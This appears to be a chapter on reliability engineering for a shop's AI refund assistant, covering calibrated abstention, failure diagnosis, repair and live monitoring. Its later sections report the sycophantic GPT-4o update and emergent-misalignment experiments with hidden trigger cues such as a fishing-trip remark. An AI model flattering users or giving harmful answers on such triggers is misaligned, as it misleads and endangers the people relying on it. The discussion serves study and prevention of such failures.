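1. For each message, take the probability that the assistant gave to the right decision and subtract it from 1. If the assistant gave the right decision 90%, its error score is 0.10.
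2. Sort the 100 error scores and take the 91st smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new message, calculate the error score that each possible decision would have if it were right. Keep every decision with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the assistant assigns a new message probabilities of 93% for a refund, 5% for a refusal and 2% for passing it to staff, only the refund remains as a possible answer, and the shop can pay it. If the probabilities are 55%, 38% and 7%, both a refund and a refusal remain, so a person should decide.

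The method uses the 91st score because the new message's unknown error score also counts in the ranking. If the new message comes from the same source as the 100 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so it has a 91/101, or 90.1%, chance of being at or below the threshold. Using the 90th score would give 89.1%, just short of the target.

This holds even if the assistant's probabilities are poor, although a poor assistant will produce larger sets and send more work to staff. The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration messages as well as new requests. With a given set of 100 calibration messages, the actual rate will typically be within about three points of 90%.

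The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift such as the January rush of gifts breaks this assumption, because the new cases no longer resemble the old ones. A stream of related messages can also break it, as Pan and colleagues note for methods used to monitor AI systems.

Even without a shift, the guarantee doesn't apply separately to each kind of request. If gifts make up 2% of messages, the sets could omit the right decision for every gift and still reach 90% overall by including it for 92% of the other messages. The shop can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for gifts if it has enough labelled examples of them.

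The 90% also doesn't apply to the decisions the assistant makes alone. If 60% of messages leave only one possible decision, and all the misses fall among them, about 17% of the automatic decisions would be wrong, because misses are 10% of all messages. The shop has to measure that error rate directly.

### Choosing when to abstain

An assistant abstains when it declines to decide, and it escalates when it passes the case to a person. Pan and colleagues count either as reliable behaviour when the system lacks support for a conclusion. But an assistant that escalates everything saves no work, so the shop needs to track both coverage, the share of requests the assistant decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those decisions. With method B in the ten-case example, deciding everything gives 100% coverage and 30% risk, while deciding only at 90% confidence gives 50% coverage and no errors.

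The right cutoff depends on costs. If a staff review costs £4 and a wrong decision costs £40 on average, the assistant should decide only when the expected cost of an error is below £4:

```
(1 − p) × £40 < £4,   so   p > 90%
```

The calculation assumes that staff always get the answer right and that p is well calibrated. The shop might accept a lower cutoff for a £5 mug than for a £190 coat.

Moon's experiments show how quickly coverage can fall. For 12 versions of small open models, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, read the probability it gave to "yes", and corrected that probability using labelled answers. Ordinary code then applied the cutoff on 500 factual questions:

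| Required confidence | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The correction used labels from the same 500 questions. Moon also calibrated the method on each collection of questions and applied it to the other, using a 75% cutoff. In the worse direction, the models answered 29% of questions and scored lower than if they had answered none.

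### Whether scoring rules reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess so readily partly because common tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so their choices tend to favour guessing.

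They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero, so the expected score from answering is

```
p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)
```

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of four points, equivalent to a target of 80%, to products that search documents before answering. The products receive no information about the penalty, because the paper aims to measure how they behave as sold.

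Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the change raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

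*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) limits the argument's reach by pointing out that a blind guess has a positive expected score on a multiple-choice question, whereas on an open question guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer. OpenAI rejects the claim that confident false answers are inevitable, on the grounds that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to any question these can't answer. It would never invent an answer, but it might answer only a very small share of questions.

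A more practical objection is that models may not follow a scoring rule even when they are told about it. In the 2026 experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated target rose. But without the double check, all four scored worse at targets of 75% and 90% than if they had always abstained. Wang and colleagues told models about penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points, but the models hardly changed how often they abstained. When the researchers themselves applied the correct cutoff to the models' stated confidence, all ten models' average scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved at high penalties, but remained below zero because the stated confidence was so inflated.

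Moon found that models can abstain more often without adjusting to the target. Telling the small open models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 75%. With that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is estimating how likely its answer is to be right. The largest models Moon tested had 32 billion weights, so leading models may do better.

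Another approach is to train a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. But Moon trained a model to follow stated targets and found the result fragile. At a 75% target, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% after Moon added a line asking it to keep its reply to a few words.

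These experiments support the claim that accuracy scores reward guessing, but they don't test whether developers would produce more cautious models if the major benchmarks changed. The shop doesn't have to wait for new benchmarks, because it can calculate a confidence score, calibrate it on its own messages and apply the cutoff in ordinary code. A change in the prompt couldn't make the assistant ignore the cutoff, since the code enforces it, but it could make the score less accurate, so the shop would have to check the calibration again.

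## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing it

A confidence cutoff will still let some wrong decisions through. Suppose a customer returns a £30 kettle from order 4821, and the assistant refunds £4,821 because it copied the order number into the amount field. The shop may recover the money, but it also needs to find out why the assistant made the mistake and stop it from happening again.

In conventional software, the programmer reproduces the failure, isolates the code responsible, explains the mistake, corrects it and adds a regression test. Each step is harder when the fault lies in a model's weights.

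### Reproducing the failure

Sending the kettle message again may not reproduce the error. The model may choose different tokens, and the assistant's input has changed because the order record now shows a refund. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs of systems in which several agents cooperate on web tasks, and ran each task three more times at temperature zero. Only 68% of the reruns failed in the same way as the original, and 41% of the tasks failed that way all three times.

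A team can reproduce failures more reliably by recording every response from the model and the tools, then replaying them. When Luan and colleagues replayed each run up to a suspect step and let the system continue live from there, 81% of the runs reproduced the failure. If every response comes from the record, the run repeats exactly, and it doesn't need bit-identical inference because it never calls the model.

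A full replay shows what happened but can't test a repair, because the tool's recorded result will always show that the £4,821 was paid. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) therefore replays only part of the run, a method called cut-point replay. Suppose the shop adds code that blocks any refund above £200. The test runs the new code on the model's recorded request for £4,821 and passes if the code blocks the payment.

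Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded incidents, including a refund whose amount came from an order number. In every case, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A test that took all its responses from the record failed on both versions, because it never ran the new code. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Their tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, but missed many others, such as a `>` changed to `>=` in a limit, because each recording tests only one input. The incidents had only three steps each, and a simulated model supplied the responses.

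Cut-point replay works well here because the repair is in conventional code. If the shop rewrites the prompt instead, the model's recorded reply to the old prompt no longer applies, and the shop has to run the model live. If the old prompt caused the error in 5% of runs, a rewording that fixed nothing would still produce ten clean runs in a row 60% of the time. The shop would need 59 clean runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

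### Removing parts of the prompt

Programmers often isolate a fault in conventional software by cutting the input down to the part that triggers the failure. The shop can do the same with its prompt by removing one paragraph at a time, but it has to compare failure rates instead of single results.

Suppose the prompt has 12 paragraphs, the assistant fails in 30% of runs, and removing one particular paragraph would reduce this to 5%. By the same calculation as for comparing two versions of an assistant, the shop needs about 32 runs of each prompt:

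```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.25²  ≈ 32
```

Testing the original prompt and 12 shortened ones therefore takes 416 runs, whereas a deterministic program would need 13. At the usual 5% significance level, there is also a roughly 40% chance that at least one of the 11 harmless paragraphs will look like the cause, so the shop should confirm any apparent cause with new runs.

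The method can also miss a cause. If two paragraphs each encourage the error, removing only one may change little. Removing a paragraph also shortens the prompt, which might itself affect the result, so it helps to replace the paragraph with neutral text of the same length.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The record of a long agent run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Researchers have therefore tried using a language model to read the record and identify the faulty step.

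Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a widely used benchmark for identifying the agent and step that caused a failure. Three experts labelled 184 failed runs, marking the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, language models identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. On the longer runs of one hand-built system, no method identified the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

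Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent commercial models on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models identified the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long runs, which averaged 29. Each model was right on only 7 to 11 of the 28 long runs, so those results are weak evidence of which model is best.

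A complete record makes the faulty step easier to identify. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified the faulty step with 30% accuracy from full records, but only 19% when they removed the inputs that each step had received. Letting the diagnosing program rerun parts of the system raised accuracy to 33%. They also define the faulty step differently from Zhang and colleagues. If the assistant enters the wrong amount at step 4 and a checking step fails to catch it at step 6, Zhang and colleagues would blame step 4, while Chen and colleagues would blame step 6, because the failure was still avoidable until then.

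Some of the reported accuracy may come from patterns in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always choosing the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on the data they studied. In their own set of customer-service runs, only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, so the label marked the point where it stopped. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

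Planted errors create other shortcuts for finding the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one agent's runs, planting an error removed all reasoning after the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time.

### Testing a diagnosis

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading the record of a finished run isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. For example, failed runs often lack a proper check, but so do many successful ones.

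Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels by trying out each diagnosis. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, with tasks such as working out compensation for late deliveries. A model reads the record of a failed run, names one step and proposes a replacement for the action taken there. The program restores the state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times as a placebo, and the score is the difference:

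```
causal repair = success rate with the replacement action
                − success rate with the original action
```

Across 62 failures, 13 models scored between 32 and 51 points, and none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. But small differences between diagnoses could greatly affect whether the agent succeeded. In one case, nine models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded at least four times out of five. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and the agent never succeeded, although it had succeeded three times out of five when it repeated its original action at that step.

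The placebo matters because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% succeeded. A team that edits the prompt, reruns a failed case and sees it succeed may therefore have repaired nothing. Luan and colleagues found less spontaneous recovery on harder tasks, where up to three complete reruns rescued at most 6.9% of failures, while one targeted correction rescued 20.2%. Even when a correction does rescue a run, it fixes only that run, and the agent may make the same mistake again.

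### Tracing behaviour to training data

Finding the step where the model entered the wrong amount doesn't explain why it did so. The refund function failed because of a missing character, but a model's error may come from the training examples from which it learned the behaviour.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours this way in *Chunky Post-Training*. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Developers assemble training data from many separate collections, and Murray and colleagues argue that models learn accidental patterns in each one. For instance, if the requests in a collection of programming examples are unusually formal, a model may respond to formal language with code.

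Researchers built one program to search for faulty behaviours in a language model and another to trace them to features of the training data. The tracing required a model with public training data, so they used Tülu 3. Many of its faults had simple causes, such as training data that illustrated a broad idea with only a narrow set of examples. Removing or rebalancing the suspect examples reduced the faulty behaviour, which is much stronger evidence that they caused it than finding similar text in the data would be.

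This work explained a learned fault and repaired it, but few users can do the same. A company that pays to use a commercial model can't inspect its training data or retrain it from an earlier stage. Murray and colleagues showed that the faults existed in the commercial models they tested and persisted after rewording, but they couldn't trace the causes.

### Where to make the repair

The shop could try to prevent another £4,821 refund in four places:

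| What the shop changes | Example | What else might change | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the model to take the amount from the order record | Any reply | The whole test set, with repeated runs |
| Training data | Add correct examples and train the model further | Any reply | The whole test set, plus messages that resemble the new examples |
| Weights or internal values | Suppress a feature linked to the error | Any reply that depends on the feature | The whole test set, with repeated runs |
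| Surrounding code | Block refunds above the price paid | Refund payments, and what the assistant does after a block | The new code, the recorded incident and the whole workflow |

Only the change to the code has effects whose limits a programmer can find by reading the code. The other three are subject to what *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. A learned model combines its inputs, so a change to one input, setting or part of the training data can alter how the model uses all the others.

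A model with just two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose a program predicts fraud from the number of refunds a customer has had and their total value. Both measures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the ideal score is the sum of the two, training gives each a weight of 1. If the shop then drops the total value and retrains, the number of refunds has to stand in for both, and its weight rises to 1.8:

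```
both inputs:        score = 1.0 × number + 1.0 × value
value removed:      score = 1.8 × number
```

The score of a customer with many low-value refunds (number 1, value −0.5) has risen from 0.5 to 1.8, although nothing about the customer has changed.

A small edit to an assistant's prompt will probably leave most of its decisions unchanged. But nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change, so whoever makes the edit to repair a failure has to retest cases that seem unrelated to it.

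### New failures behind a better average

Suppose the shop trains its assistant further and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 messages:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update repaired 70 cases and broke 50, raising accuracy from 90% to 92%. Of the 80 remaining failures, 50 are new, and the customers who sent those messages would have got the right decision the week before. If staff have learned to double-check gifts and the new errors concern damaged parcels, they will be checking the wrong cases.

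The improvement could be due to chance. If repairs and new failures were equally likely, 120 changed results would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 50 about 8% of the time.

As with reworded messages, some of the 50 failures may be due to chance. The shop should run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update, then rerun the 50 messages several times with both versions. It can then read the failures that persist and decide whether any are serious enough to stop the release.

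### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A comparison like this can only catch changes that the tests measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

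OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Users may well approve of a flattering answer at the time, so training on those ratings can reward flattery. OpenAI also reported that the results of its standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It thought that several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone might have caused the problem in combination, much as Sculley and colleagues' principle would suggest.

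Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared the longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage. The immediate repair, going back to an earlier version, was also familiar from conventional software. This works for learned systems because the old weights still exist and nobody has to understand the fault to restore them. But it discards whatever the update improved, and the developer still has to find a better way to train the next version.

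### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also cause changes that seem unrelated to the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

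One explanation is that the training strengthens a general character more than a specific skill. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) split a model's internal activations into components and looked for ones that could push it towards such answers. The component with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating it made the original model's answers worse too.

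Finding such a component doesn't guarantee a complete repair. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt to correct models by adjusting internal numerical values linked to honesty. Training on risky financial advice had raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and the adjustment reduced it only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

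Three other repairs looked much better on standard tests: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that all three can leave the fault in place for messages that resemble the original training.

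In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed a remark in the prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code.

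These experiments used deliberately bad data and older models, so their rates don't predict what would happen to a shop that trains its assistant on honest refund decisions. They do affect how the shop should test the retrained assistant. If the new examples are all about gifts, the shop should run its usual test set and also ask unrelated questions in messages that mention gifts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal values before narrow training could help predict which questions would be affected. This might eventually help teams choose such tests.

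### Whether learned faults can be fixed like bugs

The evidence partly supports Kane's view that people can't fix an AI system's faults as they fix ordinary bugs, but not the stronger claim that targeted repairs never work. Murray and colleagues found causes in the training data and reduced the faults by changing that data. Later training can also help a great deal. After Dubiński and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the programming cue.

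That would count as a good repair for many purposes, but in this experiment the researchers knew the trigger because they had created the fault. A developer who finds a fault in use usually doesn't know every kind of message that triggers it, so passing a test is weaker evidence that the fault is gone. Studies that follow a repair to a model's weights through several later updates would be more convincing, but they seem to be scarce.

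Programmers make bad repairs too, but they can read the code they changed. The most dependable repair for the kettle refund is therefore outside the model. If every refund goes through code that rejects any amount above the price paid, the shop can prevent another £4,821 refund without knowing why the model copied the order number. The model may still make the mistake, and a wrong amount below the price paid would pass the check. The shop should also correct the prompt, and keep the kettle message and several variations of it in the tests it runs on every new version.

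## Detecting failures in a running service

An assistant that has passed all its tests can still get worse in use, even if nobody changes the model. The shop's assistant depends on servers, settings and stored data, and a fault in any of them can make its replies worse. Many faults in conventional services produce an error code, which a monitoring program can count, but a language model on a faulty server may keep writing fluent replies that contain more mistakes. Because the assistant always gets some requests wrong, staff can easily attribute the extra mistakes to chance.

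Some faults in AI services return an explicit error. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents at Microsoft and found that 74% involved HTTP 500, the general code for a server failure. Monitors detected about the same share of the incidents. They detected a smaller share of generative AI incidents in a study that covered a wider range of incidents at the company, from 2020 to early 2024. In that study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) report that people rather than monitors raised 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain some of the gap.

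### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own software.

From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Anthropic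 corrected the routing on 4 September and had installed the fix everywhere by 18 September.

On 25 August, the company also installed a wrong setting on its Google TPU chips. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

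The third fault involved a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they corrected the precision problem. Removing it exposed another fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

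The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also depended on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. Users' reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so the company undid the change for that model on 12 September. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as well. It then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, which was slightly less efficient.

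Before a release, Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and it tried changes on a small group of users first. These checks didn't stop any of the three faults. The company says its evaluations didn't detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service, where they might catch misrouted requests.

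InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commentator Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests and was relying even more on evaluations. The criticism is fair for the compiler fault. Finding the most probable tokens in a list has an exact right answer, so a conventional test could have caught the fault if it had tried the batch sizes that triggered it.

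### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next series of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes, all in the product built around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that the model's weights had not changed.

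On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss acceptable, but users disagreed. Most people kept the default even after the company made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

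A second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model has a record of why it took each step. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Each deletion also stopped the service from reusing stored results, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

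The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April. When they later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and all the related code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

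Idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case, were common for some users. Willison (2026) had 11 open at the time and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

The last change was an addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic began instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

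As in 2025, users noticed the problem before Anthropic could reproduce it. According to a blog post by cozypet, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, compared 6,852 Claude Code sessions with an earlier baseline and found that performance had fallen. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the same version as the public, and to run a broad set of tests on every model whenever it changes the system prompt. It will also use a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

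### Faults outside the model

None of these six changes altered what Claude had learned, so further training would have been the wrong repair. Five were in ordinary code or settings. The sixth, the prompt line, is a less clear case because its text contained no error and only tests of the model's behaviour could show the harm.

Older machine-learning systems had similar problems. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined about a decade of outages in one of Google's largest pipelines, a chain of programs that continuously processes data and trains models. Most of the outages did not centre on machine learning and had more to do with spreading work across many computers. In a talk summarising the study, McGlohon (2021) said that 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Underwood was head of reliability at Anthropic during the 2025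 incidents.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Microsoft's records, attributing 27.2% of severe incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration and 21.5% to bugs in code, with the rest due to customers' usage and operators' errors. In one example, faulty graphics processors made a model produce gibberish. But these companies run models for others, and their incident records may leave out cases where a model has learned the wrong thing. The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that training can cause a serious failure in a service otherwise working normally.

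### Targets for answer quality

Site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed for running large services, starts from a measurable target, such as answering 99.9% of requests within two seconds. The remaining 0.1% is the team's error budget. The team can release changes freely while some of the budget is left, but when it runs out, the team stops adding features and works on reliability.

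The shop can set a similar target for its assistant's decisions, though payments to strangers need a separate limit. If the assistant handles 200 refund requests a day and the shop accepts wrong decisions on 2% of them, the budget for a 30-day month is 120 wrong decisions. An assistant that is wrong 3% of the time would use up that budget in 20 days.

A program can count slow replies exactly, but a person has to judge whether a decision was right. If staff check 20 decisions a day, they will find about 12 wrong ones a month at a 2% error rate and 18 at 3%. Even if the rate stays at 2%, they will find 18 or more in about 6% of months. If the shop treated the budget as an exact count, it would sometimes halt releases when the error rate had not risen.

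### Gradual release and rollback

In a gradual release, a small share of customers gets the new version first, so a bad change harms fewer people. This reveals large increases in the failure rate much sooner than small ones. By the power calculation used earlier, telling a 3% failure rate from 2% with 80% power takes about 3,800 judged requests for each version. If the shop gives the new version 5% of its traffic, or 10 requests a day, collecting that many will take more than a year. An even split would take 38 days, and at two minutes per decision, staff would spend more than 250 hours judging both groups. If the new version failed 10% of the time, about 130 requests for each version would be enough, and the 5% group would supply them in two weeks.

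A comparison of the right groups can reduce this work enormously. Suppose, with invented failure rates, that a correctly routed request fails 2% of the time and a misrouted one 12%. The table uses the shares of misrouted requests from Anthropic's incident:

| What the team compares | Failure rates | Judged requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests before and after the fault, with 0.8% misrouted | 2% and 2.08% | About 490,000 |
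| All requests before and after the fault, with 16% misrouted | 2% and 3.6% | About 1,700 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 2% and 12% | About 100 |

The last comparison is possible only if the service records which server handled each request. The shop can't see its provider's servers, but it can record the model version, prompt, settings and tools for every decision.

Some faults also take time to appear. A soak period keeps a new version at a small share of traffic for a fixed time, even if the early results look good. Claude Code's caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a ten-minute test of a new session could not have triggered it. A soak period of several days would have included many resumed sessions, though someone would still have had to notice that they were going badly.

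If a release goes wrong, the team can often go back to the previous version, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues found that rollback resolved 15.2% of severe incidents. Code changes resolved only 7.6% of them, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) also relied on going back to earlier models.

A rollback requires the old version and some idea of which change to undo. If the shop changes its prompt in the same week its provider updates the model, restoring the old prompt may not restore the old behaviour. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model. A rollback also doesn't recover refunds the assistant has already paid.

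### Sentinel cases

A sentinel case is a fixed request with a known right answer that a team sends to the live service at regular intervals. The shop might send the same 1,000 test messages every week, with payments disabled, and compare each decision with the previous week's. Suppose 20 decisions change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If the service hasn't changed, there is less than a 2% chance that 20 or more of 28 changed decisions would be for the worse. As with two versions of the assistant, comparing results message by message can detect smaller drops than comparing overall scores.

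In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at Amazon for checking whether a faster version of a model has become less accurate. It detected drops as small as 0.3%. They recommend removing test questions that always get the same result, because these take resources to run but add no information. They cut one benchmark nearly in half this way while keeping most of the useful questions. The remaining questions are unusually difficult, so the average score on them doesn't show how often customers get a right answer.

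The shop can also check cheaply whether its provider has changed the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token and track the average probabilities that the service reports. This can detect a change as small as a single step of further training, and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of queries. Neither method shows whether a change made the model worse. Both would have missed all three Claude Code problems, because those problems did not affect the model that developers reached directly.

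The shop should also spread its sentinel messages across separate sessions. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, 100 requests routed separately have a 55% chance of reaching it at least once. If the service keeps each session on one server and the shop sends all 100 messages in one session, the chance is only 0.8%. Some sentinel sessions should sit idle for an hour before they continue.

### When the right answer comes late

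Sentinel cases cover only requests that somebody thought to include. For real requests, the shop may learn the right answer weeks later or never. A customer who is wrongly refused may complain the same day or just shop elsewhere. A customer who gets a refund by mistake has little reason to report it, so the shop may not discover the error until an accountant checks the month's payments. By then the assistant will have handled about 6,000 more requests.

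*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, lists delayed, costly and missing answers among the main obstacles to monitoring. Asking users doesn't fully solve the problem. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. This may be why the public is often the first to notice a decline in a model's quality, as Underwood observed in *ML Outage Fable* (2021).

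While it waits for answers, a team can watch for drift, a change over time in the requests or the system's responses. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of requests in each group with its usual share:

```
index = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)
```

In the shop's invented January figures, ordinary purchases fall from 95% of requests to 75%, gifts rise from 2% to 20% and damaged parcels rise from 3% to 5%. The index is 0.47, well above 0.25, the threshold for a large shift under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, even though nothing has broken. A faulty compiler could ruin the replies without changing the requests, so the shop should also monitor its replies by tracking measures such as the share of refusals and the number of customers who write again within three days.

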